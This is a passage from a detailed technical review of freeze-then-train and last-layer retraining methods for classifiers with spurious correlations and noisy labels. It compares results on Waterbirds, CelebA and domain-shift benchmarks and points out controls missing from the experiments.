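$$\frac{c}{c\alpha-(1-\alpha)} \ \text{ on ERM's mixture,} \qquad -\frac{1-\alpha}{c\alpha-(1-\alpha)} \ \text{ on PCA's}$$

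In the theorem, "ERM's mixture" is the output of the whole trained network, including the frozen features' contribution. Training still drives that output towards $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$, because freezing some features does not change which predictor has the lowest training error. The refitted layer can reproduce the trained output by keeping the old weights, and it can also scale that output and add a multiple of the PCA mixture.

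By the same reasoning, a frozen feature that measured only the shortcut would also work in the linear model, because five times (0.2, 0.8) minus four times (0, 1) is again (1, 0). This works only if ERM has kept some of the core feature, which it always does in the model because $\alpha$ is never zero. A real network might not keep any of it. If an encoder trained on Dominoes has lost the photograph entirely, subtracting the digit can't recover it, so the frozen features must contain the core feature themselves.

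### More inputs than features

This example is easy because any two distinct directions span the whole plane, so a second feature from almost any source would work as well. The theorem is more interesting when there are far more input dimensions than features and the last layer can use only a small part of the input space.

Suppose that the core inputs also vary in 5,000 other directions, each with a variance of about 3 and no relation to the label. These might be the bird's pose, size or lighting. PCA with 512 components keeps the mixture (1, 1.28), which has a variance of 22.8, and fills the other 511 places with irrelevant directions. The second mixture of core and shortcut, at right angles to the first, has a variance of only 2.2, the lowest of the 5,002 directions in this example. PCA drops it, so the frozen features alone can't separate core from shortcut. The trained features supply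 the missing direction because ERM learns features that predict the label, regardless of how much they vary.

The proof generalises this to a core direction that lies within $k$ directions of high variance. The core and the shortcut then lie within a space spanned by $k+1$ principal components of the full input, and the $k$ largest of these are certain to be among the frozen features. Core and shortcut span a plane, and a plane inside a $(k+1)$-dimensional space must intersect any $k$-dimensional subspace in at least a line. That line is the mixture $(\beta, c\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the direction of the shortcut. PCA therefore always retains some mixture of the two, but the proof does not determine the proportions.

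If the frozen set also includes the last of the $k+1$ components, PCA has preserved the core and shortcut features separately, and the last layer doesn't need the features trained by ERM. In the example, this would happen if the 5,000 irrelevant directions had a variance of 2 instead of 3. The trained features are thus essential in only some of the cases the theorem covers. Outside the linear model, they can also capture features of the birds that the pretrained encoder lacks.

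### When the mixtures are nearly parallel

Subtraction works poorly when the two mixtures are almost the same. Most of the core signal then cancels along with the shortcut, and the last layer needs large weights of opposite sign to restore the core signal. In the formula for the weights, the denominator $c\alpha - (1-\alpha)$ approaches zero as $c$ approaches $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The next table varies only the core noise, with the signal variance fixed at 10 and the shortcut noise at 1. It gives each mixture as the amount of shortcut per unit of core.

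| Core noise | ERM's mixture | PCA's mixture | Weight on ERM's, scaled as $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ | Weight on PCA's, scaled as $(1, c)$ | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 2.80 | −0.87 | 7.8 |
| 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | no solution | no solution | – |
| 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.12 | −29.2 | 14.3 | 855 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.13 | −7.7 | 4.1 | 59 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.28 | −2.4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

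PCA's mixture hardly changes as the core noise varies, while ERM's changes with the ratio of the two noises. The two mixtures coincide at a core noise of 1.11, the value that the theorem excludes. At that value, a last layer with only these two mixtures would have about twice the lowest possible error, however long training lasted.

The last column is the square of the weight on ERM's mixture, and it multiplies the $O(1/t)$ term in the theorem. After a finite time, the trained network is still slightly off its final direction, and refitting magnifies that error. With a core noise of 1.2, the factor is about 150 times as large as with a core noise of 4. If the other constants in the bound stayed the same, training would have to last about 150 times as long to give the same guarantee. The theorem holds for almost every noise level, but its guarantee is weak over a range around the excluded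 value, where the two noises are similar.

Limited refitting data make the problem worse. The Waterbirds set that Ye and colleagues use for refitting has only 1,199 images, fewer than the 2,048 features. Many different linear classifiers can fit so few images perfectly, and the penalty on large weights helps to decide among them. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse what such a penalty does. They write the loss in terms of the directions along which the features vary:

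$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i\,v^\top z_i\big) + \tau\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

Here $z_i$ holds the features of image $i$, rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction, $v_j$ is the classifier's weight on direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the original variance along that direction, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by $\lambda_j$ makes the penalty larger for weights on directions with little variance.

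Two nearly parallel mixtures differ only along such a direction. Even in the easier case with a core noise of 4, the two features have a variance of 12.4 along one direction and 0.24 along the other in the new conditions, so the penalty is about 52 times as heavy on the second direction, the one used for the subtraction. A strong penalty would push the last layer back towards a compromise between core signal and shortcut noise. Tuning the penalty on held-out images, as Ye and colleagues do, should limit this effect, but exact cancellation still requires large weights, which the penalty discourages.

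Holstege and colleagues propose **whitening** the features before fitting, or rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and all directions have equal variance. The penalty then treats every direction alike. When there are many features and few images, whitening greatly inflates directions that have almost no variance and may contain little information. To counter this, they adjust the estimated variances before rescaling. Ye and colleagues do not describe any such step in their refitting procedure.

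### Limits of the label-free stage

PCA can only recombine features the encoder already computes, so it fails on an untrained encoder. The method as Ye and colleagues tested it therefore depends on a good pretrained encoder, which has learned many of the useful features before the first stage begins.

When the label-free step misses the core feature, the method amounts to ERM with slightly fewer features, since it trains 1,536 and the other 512 contribute nothing. Whether losing those 512 matters depends on how much of a ResNet-50's output the task needs.

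Ye and colleagues suggest replacing PCA with contrastive learning when the encoder is untrained, but they did not test this. The method they cite as an example, *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), is a poor fit because it uses labels in both stages. It first trains a classifier by ERM and uses the classifier's predictions as a guess at the shortcut. It then trains a second network to give similar features to images with the same label but different predictions, and dissimilar features to images with different labels but the same prediction. For example, if the first classifier mistook a waterbird on land for a landbird, the second network would learn to give that image features similar to those of waterbirds on water.

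This is a sensible way to remove a shortcut when the labels are right. With wrong labels, the second stage would move the features of some waterbirds closer to those of landbirds, and the frozen features would contain the errors that freezing is supposed to keep out. The contrastive version that matches two altered copies of the same image would avoid this problem because it needs no class labels.

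## What retraining the last layer requires

Preserving the core features helps only if the last layer can be retrained to use them. Freeze-then-train takes its retraining procedure from Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2022 to repair classifiers trained by ERM. DFR needs labelled examples in which the shortcut does not predict the label, and it works best when the encoder has not been trained on those examples.

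### Deep Feature Reweighting

DFR refits the last layer by averaging ten logistic regressions, each fit to a balanced draw of held-out images, much as freeze-then-train does in its fourth stage. It first rescales each feature to mean zero and variance one, which, unlike whitening, leaves the correlations between features in place. The images are grouped by their combination of label and shortcut. Each draw contains every held-out image from the smallest group and the same number, chosen at random, from each of the other groups.

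With the two classes coded as 1 and −1, each fit minimises

$$\sum_j |w_j| + C\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)$$

where $z_i$ holds the features of image $i$, $w$ and $b$ are the new last layer, and $C$ sets how much fitting the labels counts relative to keeping the weights small. Penalising absolute values drives many weights to exactly zero. On Waterbirds each fit has only about 500 images for 2,048 features, and without the penalty worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging lets the classifier draw on more of the larger groups than a single balanced set contains. On CelebA, one fit gave 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

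Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two text datasets with BERT, a pretrained language model, as the encoder. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never". In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last row is for Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which trains the network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

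| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no refitting | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Refitted on balanced held-out data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Refitted on balanced training data that the encoder had already seen | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Refitted on balanced training data, with the exceptions kept from the encoder | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
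| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

With these results, DFR matched the best methods of 2022, and it needs group labels only for the held-out set, while group DRO needs them for every training example. But average accuracy, weighted by the group sizes in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

The third row shows that balance alone is not enough. The encoder represents the exceptions it was trained on differently from new ones, so a last layer fitted to the old exceptions works poorly on new ones. In the fourth row, the team removed the smallest groups from the encoder's training data and saved them for refitting. On CivilComments, this encoder scored 8.4% on the worst group before refitting and 66.5% afterwards. On Waterbirds, a balanced sample from the training set can have at most 224 images, because the set has only 56 waterbirds on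 land.

DFR trains on the held-out images, whereas most competing methods use them only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such images should train on them. They also fine-tuned an entire ImageNet-pretrained network on the balanced held-out set alone, without the biased training set. This network reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, so the thousands of biased training images added only about four points.

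### Balancing by the shortcut alone

Ye and colleagues balance their samples only by the shortcut, which in Waterbirds is the background, and not by bird type. This alone does not stop the background from predicting the bird type. The Waterbirds training set has 1,241 images with water. Drawing the same number with land would add about 20 waterbirds and 1,221 landbirds, and the background alone would still classify 92% of the combined sample correctly. Their procedure works on Waterbirds because the held-out images already have half the birds of each type on each background.

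CelebA is less clear. In the test images, 82% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The refitting images are supposed to come from the same conditions, so gender probably still predicts hair colour in them after balancing. If so, refitting does not train the last layer to ignore gender.

Grouping by the shortcut also makes the scores look better. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a last layer on ImageNet features, with no further training of the encoder, and got 88.7% on the worst of four groups on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. The corresponding figures of Ye and colleagues, with two groups and no added noise, are 93.2% and 92.5%. Within a two-group score, high accuracy on the many landbirds can hide low accuracy on the few waterbirds. (Their CelebA is also a reduced version, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap.)

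The labels used to refit the last layer are as noisy as the training labels, so at 10% noise about 120 of the 1,199 held-out Waterbirds labels are wrong. The team flipped these labels regardless of the background, which is a mild form of error. If annotators had used the background to guess the bird, the refitted layer would learn from their labels to rely on the background.

Anyone using the method needs either to know what the shortcut is and have enough exceptions to it to balance the groups, or to have labelled examples from the new conditions. In their tests on changes of image style, Ye and colleagues refit the last layer on labelled images in the new style, so they need no groups. Someone who doesn't suspect a shortcut and has no labelled data from the place where the classifier will be used can do neither.

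### How much depends on the encoder

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to compare encoders trained in many different ways, refitting the last layer of each on the same balanced data. On Waterbirds, refitting raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. After refitting, no method designed for robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points on any of their six datasets. Most of group DRO's advantage evidently comes from a better last layer.

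Izmailov and colleagues did not add label noise to these datasets, so their result does not rule out the damage that Ye and colleagues found at high core noise. Freeze-then-train may still improve on ERM in that setting. Izmailov and colleagues also leave open whether some method can learn much better features than ERM from the same starting network.

The choice of starting network mattered far more than the training method. Across 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, those with the highest average accuracy before refitting the last layer also had the highest worst-group accuracy after it. ConvNeXt Large, a bigger and newer image network than ResNet-50, reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. Refitting helped little on a set of chest X-rays, where the original last layer already seemed to weight the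 features well.

On Waterbirds, pretraining already supplies much of what the last layer needs. A ResNet-50 with no earlier training on Waterbirds scored 88.2% after its last layer was refitted, compared with 92.9% when the whole network was first trained on the dataset. For a ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on the larger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the same bird types, training on Waterbirds raised the score only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Their advice is also relevant to freeze-then-train, because its frozen features are recombined ImageNet features.

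Kirichenko and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from random weights instead of pretrained ones. After refitting the last layer, the model scored 53.9% on Waterbirds and 85.0% on CelebA, which has over 30 times as many training images. Results on CelebA depend more on what the encoder learns from the task's own data, so CelebA is the better dataset for detecting damage or improvement to the encoder's features. Pretraining does not have to use labels. In a comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, contrastive pretraining performed nearly as well as supervised pretraining.

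Even routine training choices can affect the features. Blanking out a random block of each training image lowered accuracy on Waterbirds, measured after retraining the last layer. The team suspects that the block often covers the whole bird, which is small, but seldom the whole background.

### Shortcut features that stay in the encoder

Refitting doesn't change the encoder, so any shortcut features remain in it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how such features arise, using inputs made of +1s and −1s. In one task, the core feature is the product of ten of these numbers, which always equals the label, and the shortcut is the product of four others. The two products agree in 90% of the training examples. A product of four is easier to learn than a product of ten, so the researchers can control each feature's complexity by choosing how many numbers to multiply.

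In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on an unlimited supply of new examples. The neurons split into one set with large weights on the core inputs and another with large weights on the shortcut inputs. The core neurons developed gradually, and more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when core and shortcut agreed in 99% of examples. The shortcut neurons did not fade after that, and their last-layer weights stayed stable, especially when the correlation was strong.

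Refitting can work when separate neurons carry the core and shortcut features, because the new last layer can reduce its weights on the shortcut neurons and leave its other weights unchanged. Qiu and colleagues report that this reduction accounts for most of the gain from refitting, both on their synthetic datasets and on several image datasets. The synthetic tasks have no core noise, and the linear theory of Ye and colleagues also implies that refitting works in that case.

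Some real encoders retain less information about the shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to predict the shortcut from the features. On Waterbirds, the background was about as easy to predict after training as before, but on CelebA, gender became harder to predict in many of the networks.

Neurons in a real encoder may also respond to both features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, the team pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for refitting, which matched the size of each other group in the refitting set, and onto 479 for testing.

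| Group | Accuracy with ERM | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy on the group where ERM did worst rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. Worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch became the worst group.

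After refitting, the team found neurons that responded to the patch, neurons that responded to the lesion, and some that did both. The mixed neurons responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion when there wasn't. Refitting set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those on patch-only neurons, but it kept some of the mixed neurons. The last layer can only scale a neuron's output as a whole, so it can't separate the two responses. These findings rely on maps of where each neuron is active in example images, which the team concedes may be inaccurate.

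Under ERM, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so the patch is unlikely to explain the errors there. A more likely cause is that benign images outnumber malignant ones by more than seven to one in training. After refitting, the network did better in both classes on images with a patch than on those without. One possible explanation is that pasted patches look different from real ones. The patch's appearance would then reveal the class, and the added images would have introduced a new shortcut into a nominally balanced set.

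### Why the balance of the held-out set matters

By 2023, researchers had reported that refitting the last layer on a held-out part of the training set improved worst-group accuracy, even though exceptions are as rare there as in the rest. This was appealing because it would require no group labels. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) concluded that most of the improvement came from differences in balance.

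They began with another idea, called neural collapse. Late in training, a network may give all training images of a class nearly the same features, close to an average that the largest group dominates. Held-out images do not collapse in this way. Gradient descent on them might therefore find the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, and such a boundary can be fairer to small groups. The team measured collapse by

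$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_A\Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ the covariance of the features within classes and $\Sigma_R$ the covariance of the class averages. Complete collapse would bring this to zero. It stayed well away from zero on all four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The refitted layer was also still far from the predicted boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. Hill and colleagues rejected the idea.

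To test the alternative, they set the ratio of exceptions to ordinary examples within each class to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, separately for ERM training and for refitting, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks without refitting also trained on the data held out for refitting. Refitting clearly helped only when the held-out set had a higher ratio than the training set, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. On CivilComments, a network refitted at a given ratio scored about the same as one trained entirely at that ratio.

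When they repeated the comparison with the benchmarks' natural proportions, refitting on data with the same group ratio was worse than ERM or within one standard deviation of it on all four datasets. Each setting had three runs, but the conclusion is convincing because they controlled the ratios directly. However, an equal ratio isn't always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

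Hill and colleagues traced the earlier gains to two sources. On Waterbirds, the earlier study had refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, which is far better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, its class-balancing method had weakened the ERM networks it started from, which left more room for improvement.

### Refitting with fewer group labels

Balancing the classes requires only the ordinary labels, and it can also bring the groups closer to balance. In the full CelebA training set, giving blond and non-blond images equal total weight raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%. But class balancing cannot change the proportions within a class, so 95% of the waterbirds would still be on water. Hill and colleagues found that refitting the last layer with balanced classes could match the best class-balanced ERM network, even when the encoder came from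 a much worse network. Full group balance still gave consistently better worst-group accuracy.

Automatic feature reweighting, a method from 2023, tries to find the exceptions by looking at the network's mistakes. As Hill and colleagues describe it, it gives held-out example $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct class, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to favour mistakes. Suppose that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.10 for one on land. With $\gamma = 4$, the second image has 30 times the weight of the first. Since waterbirds on water are 19 times as common in the training distribution, the exceptions would then have more total weight than the ordinary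 images. With $\gamma = 0$, only the class balancing is left.

The examples must be held out for this to work, because a network that fits its training set perfectly gives the correct class a high probability on every training example. The method also needs a value for $\gamma$. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field are tuned with group labels, including those presented as training without them.

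Hill and colleagues expect refitting methods that don't use group labels to be no more accurate than DFR. The loss in accuracy from using less information varies by dataset. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Correct-N-Contrast, which doesn't refit and uses group labels only to choose its settings, scored 88.5% on Waterbirds, about four points below DFR, and 88.8% on CelebA, slightly above DFR. Refitting on exceptions held out from the training set removes the need for separate balanced data but still requires group labels. It lowered accuracy by three points on Waterbirds and didn't lower it on CelebA.

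Weighting by mistakes is vulnerable to wrong labels, because a mislabelled image also gets a low $\hat{p}_i$. In data like the Waterbirds training set, 10% label noise would produce about twice as many mislabelled images as there are exceptions, so the refitted layer would learn largely from wrong labels. Ye and colleagues designed freeze-then-train for noisy labels. They avoid this problem with balanced draws, which they can make only because they know the background of every held-out image.

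## How freeze-then-train scored on the benchmarks

Freeze-then-train clearly beat ERM on Waterbirds when Ye and colleagues flipped at least 6% of the labels. With fewer flipped labels, and on CelebA at every noise level, the two methods scored within a point of each other. On Dominoes, freeze-then-train led by about four points on average. Every method in these comparisons had its last layer refitted, so the scores measure how useful the trained encoders are, regardless of how much weight the original last layer put on the shortcut.

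### The design and the rival methods

Ye and colleagues compared freeze-then-train, at $p = 0.25$, with ERM and three other methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. They started from ImageNet-pretrained encoders, added 0 to 10% core noise by flipping labels, and averaged ten runs of each method at each noise level.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides the training data into environments and penalises an encoder if the best last layer differs between environments. The team doesn't state which environments it used on Waterbirds and CelebA.

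CVaR-DRO minimises the average loss over only the worst-handled examples. The fraction that counts is a setting, and on Waterbirds it was 20%.

JTT, from *Just Train Twice* (2021), first trains a network by ERM for a limited time and lists the training examples the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats those examples many times and includes all others once. Like CVaR-DRO, it needs no group labels for the training set, because it uses the first network's mistakes to find the exceptions.

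Group DRO appears only in the tests on image style.

### Results with added label noise

The table gives worst-group accuracy after refitting.

| Dataset | Core noise | ERM | IRM | CVaR-DRO | JTT | Freeze-then-train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0% | 95.0 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 93.3 | 94.5 |
| | 2% | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| | 4% | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 92.9 |
| | 6% | 90.8 | 91.5 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 92.8 |
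| | 8% | 88.5 | 88.8 | 77.8 | 82.0 | 92.7 |
| | 10% | 87.6 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 92.4 |
| | Mean | 91.4 | 91.7 | 85.7 | 86.0 | 93.1 |
| CelebA | 0% | 95.0 | 95.2 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
| | 10% | 92.4 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 80.5 | 93.1 |
| | Mean | 94.2 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 94.5 |

On Waterbirds, freeze-then-train's average lead over ERM comes entirely from the three highest noise levels. With no added noise, it scores half a point below ERM. As noise rises to 10%, ERM loses 7.4 points and freeze-then-train loses 2.1.

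On CelebA, the average lead is 0.3 points, which is about nine of the 3,026 women or 23 of the 7,715 men in the test set. Ye and colleagues report averages without standard deviations, so it is unclear whether a lead this small would appear again in another set of runs.

Qiao and Low attribute some of the success of IRM and group DRO to a built-in robustness to label noise. These results show little sign of that. IRM scores slightly higher than ERM on Waterbirds, but both lose 7.4 points as the noise rises.

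On Dominoes, freeze-then-train averaged 78.1% accuracy on the worst group over the 25 combinations of photograph noise and digit noise, 4.1 points above ERM. The largest gain was nine points, in a setting where the photographs were noisier than the digits. ERM was the only other method tested on this dataset, but this is probably the best evidence for freeze-then-train, because the added noise doesn't use up the correctly labelled exceptions as it does on Waterbirds.

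### Why upweighting mistakes fails when labels are wrong

CVaR-DRO scored 77.8% on Waterbirds at 6, 8 and 10% noise, both on average and on the worst group. A classifier that always predicts "landbird" would get the same score, since landbirds make up 77.8% of the test images on either background. The refitted layer apparently got no useful information from the features, although the ImageNet encoder at the start of training supports an accuracy of about 93%. JTT scored close to 77.8% at 10% noise. On CelebA, JTT scored below the 82% that a classifier would get on its worse group by predicting "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man.

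Ye and colleagues blame the emphasis on misclassified examples, many of which count as misclassified only because their labels are wrong. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) describes the underlying conflict. Methods for handling wrong labels assume that low-loss examples have correct labels and play down the rest, while methods for handling shortcuts look for high-loss examples, which they assume are free of the shortcut. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) likewise found, in experiments with noisy training data, that methods that look for high-loss examples, such as JTT, push the network to memorise mislabelled ones.

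The way the team flipped labels makes the conflict unusually severe. Suppose that JTT's first network relies entirely on the background. Its mistakes are then the images whose label disagrees with the background. There are always 240 of these, because the team held the shortcut noise at 5%. With a core noise of $\eta$, the share of them that are ordinary images with a wrong label is

$$\frac{4795\,\eta/2}{240} \approx 10\,\eta$$

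The mislabelled share of the images that JTT picks out would be 20% at a core noise of 2%, 60% at 6% and 100% at 10%. If JTT repeated each picked image 50 times at 10% noise, these mislabelled images alone would make up over 70% of the second network's training data.

The flipping affects the exceptions proportionally much more than the other images. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study noise that falls only on the small groups, which they call a previously overlooked failure mode. They found that it badly hurt even a method designed to handle both shortcuts and label noise. Their own method weights each training image according to how well its features match a reference set with known groups. It needs correct labels for that set, whereas freeze-then-train managed with noisy labels in its refitting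 data.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* proposes another remedy, which is to upweight only groups that a simple feature can pick out within a class. Randomly mislabelled images don't form such a group. But on Waterbirds at 10% noise, the images labelled "waterbird" with a land background do form one, and all of them are mislabelled landbirds, so the restriction would probably not help there.

The settings may also have contributed to the low scores. The developers of JTT choose its settings by worst-group error on a validation set. They point out that JTT becomes ERM if the mistakes are repeated only once, so with a large enough validation set it should do at least as well as ERM. Ye and colleagues didn't retune JTT for noisy labels. They took the settings for JTT and CVaR-DRO from the original JTT study, including a weight decay on Waterbirds 1,000 times as strong as they used for ERM. Weight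 decay pulls all the weights towards zero, and at this strength it could have erased the features when the labels gave no consistent signal.

The CelebA results partly support this. With weaker weight decay and a very low learning rate, CVaR-DRO lost only 1.8 points between 0 and 10% noise, while ERM lost 2.6. CVaR-DRO's scores stayed within a point of the original ImageNet encoder's, so training may hardly have changed the features. The Waterbirds results show that settings chosen on clean data can fail badly on noisy data. How JTT and CVaR-DRO would do after retuning is unknown.

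### Changes of image style

Ye and colleagues also tried the method on PACS (seven object classes), Office-Home (65) and VLCS (five), which had no added noise and no particular shortcut. Each dataset has four domains, such as photographs, paintings and sketches. They trained on three domains, then refitted the last layer and measured accuracy on the fourth. The table gives the average over the four choices of test domain.

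| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Freeze-then-train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 91.7 | 72.4 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| Office-Home | 76.6 | 48.3 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| VLCS | 83.3 | 64.4 | 83.5 | 85.6 |

Freeze-then-train was the most accurate method in 10 of the 12 test domains. Group DRO won on the sketches in PACS and on the product images in Office-Home. The average lead over group DRO was 1.3 points.

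Researchers normally use the three datasets to test a model on a domain from which it has had no labelled images. Here the team refitted the last layer on labelled images from the test domain, and it does not state how it divided that domain's images between refitting and testing. The scores are therefore higher than they would be in the standard test, and they show which encoder is the best starting point for a new last layer.

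IRM's results are puzzling. On Office-Home it scored 28 points below ERM, though its last layer had the same chance to adapt. On Waterbirds and CelebA the two methods scored almost the same. The default settings may have damaged IRM's features on these datasets, in which case outperforming it is weak evidence that a method works well.

The team gives no result for the original ImageNet encoder on these datasets, and that encoder might have done well. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), training a new last layer on a frozen pretrained encoder was more accurate than fine-tuning the whole network on 8 of 10 datasets with changed conditions. It averaged 66.2%, compared with 59.3% for fine-tuning. On data from the original conditions, fine-tuning was more accurate, with 85.1% compared with 82.9%. The last layer in that study learned only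 from the original conditions, so the numbers don't apply directly here. But since the team added no label noise to the three style datasets, the general usefulness of pretrained features is a more natural explanation for the gains there than the theory about noisy labels.

### Varying the unsupervised fraction

The team's test of different values of $p$ best indicates where the gain on Waterbirds comes from. At $p = 1$, the opposite extreme from plain ERM ($p = 0$), PCA keeps all 2,048 components, which only rotates the features. A rotation doesn't affect the refitted classifier, because the penalty on its weights depends only on their total squared size. The result is therefore the original ImageNet network with a new last layer, and the thousands of biased training images have not influenced its features.

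On Waterbirds, this untouched network averages 92.9% on the worst group, 1.5 points above ERM and 0.2 below freeze-then-train at $p = 0.25$. The next table compares the intermediate values of $p$ with the better of the two extremes at each noise level.

| Core noise | Better extreme | Its score | $p = 0.25$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ERM | 95.0 | 94.5 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
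| 2% | ERM | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 94.1 |
| 4% | ERM | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 93.7 |
| 6% | untouched | 93.0 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| 8% | untouched | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| 10% | untouched | 93.1 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 93.0 |

At the three noise levels where freeze-then-train beats ERM by a clear margin, the untouched network does as well as or better than the main setting of $p = 0.25$. Most of the gain on Waterbirds seems to come from not letting bad labels change good ImageNet features. Someone who knew the labels were this noisy could skip the supervised stage with almost no loss in performance.

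Combining the two kinds of features helps somewhat. With $p = 0.5$ or 0.75, the method beats both extremes at 2, 4 and 6% noise, by up to 0.9 points. Combining them is also safer when users don't know how noisy their labels are, and they rarely do. Intermediate values of $p$ are never more than 0.7 points below the better extreme, while ERM falls as much as 5.5 points below it.

On CelebA, by contrast, the untouched network averages 92.2%, two points below ERM's 94.2%. Training on the task's own images evidently adds something that the ImageNet features lack, which agrees with the earlier findings of Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues on the two datasets. Freeze-then-train keeps that benefit but adds little to it, averaging 94.5% at $p = 0.25$, 94.2% at 0.5 and 94.1% at 0.75.

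Ye and colleagues report that the best value of $p$ rises with the noise. That is roughly true on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA, where 0.25 is the best value or ties for it at every noise level. They used 0.25 in all the main comparisons even though it has the lowest average of the three intermediate values on Waterbirds, so they didn't choose $p$ to make the method look better.

### What the comparisons leave out

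The experiments compare an encoder that keeps some of its pretrained features with one whose features can all change during training. They don't test whether a useful encoder can be learned without labels, because PCA recombines features that were learned using ImageNet's labels.

Freeze-then-train also uses two networks where ERM uses one. Both methods give the last layer the same number of features, but freeze-then-train's come from two encoders with different training histories, and that alone can help. *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022) joined the features of networks deliberately trained in similar ways. The joined features were only slightly better than one network's on familiar data, but far better when the task or the conditions changed. A single network as large as all the networks combined did worse than the joined features. *No One Representation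 to Rule Them All* (2021) also found that joining features from two networks raised the accuracy of a new last layer, and that the gain grew as their training methods diverged. The training of freeze-then-train's two encoders differs considerably, since one comes straight from ImageNet and the other is a copy that has since trained on Waterbirds.

Three controls would separate the possible causes, each with 2,048 features in total:

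- Join the features of two encoders that ERM has trained separately on the task. If this does as well as freeze-then-train, the second network accounts for the gain.
- Train one encoder by ERM and add the ImageNet features only afterwards, before refitting. This would test whether the frozen features need to be present during training.
- Replace the principal components with random combinations of the ImageNet features. This would test whether PCA matters.

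Ye and colleagues report none of these controls. Their linear theory suggests that the order in the second control makes no difference, because the last layer needs only the two mixtures of core and shortcut, and it can combine them equally well even if the frozen ones are added late. A real network might behave differently, because if the frozen features already predict most labels, there is less pressure on the trainable encoder to learn the same information.

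The artificial noise limits the conclusions too. Ordinary Waterbirds already contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, so only the row for 0% added noise uses the labels researchers would normally work with. ERM and IRM score higher than freeze-then-train in that row. The other rows add errors artificially, and annotators may not make mistakes in the same pattern.

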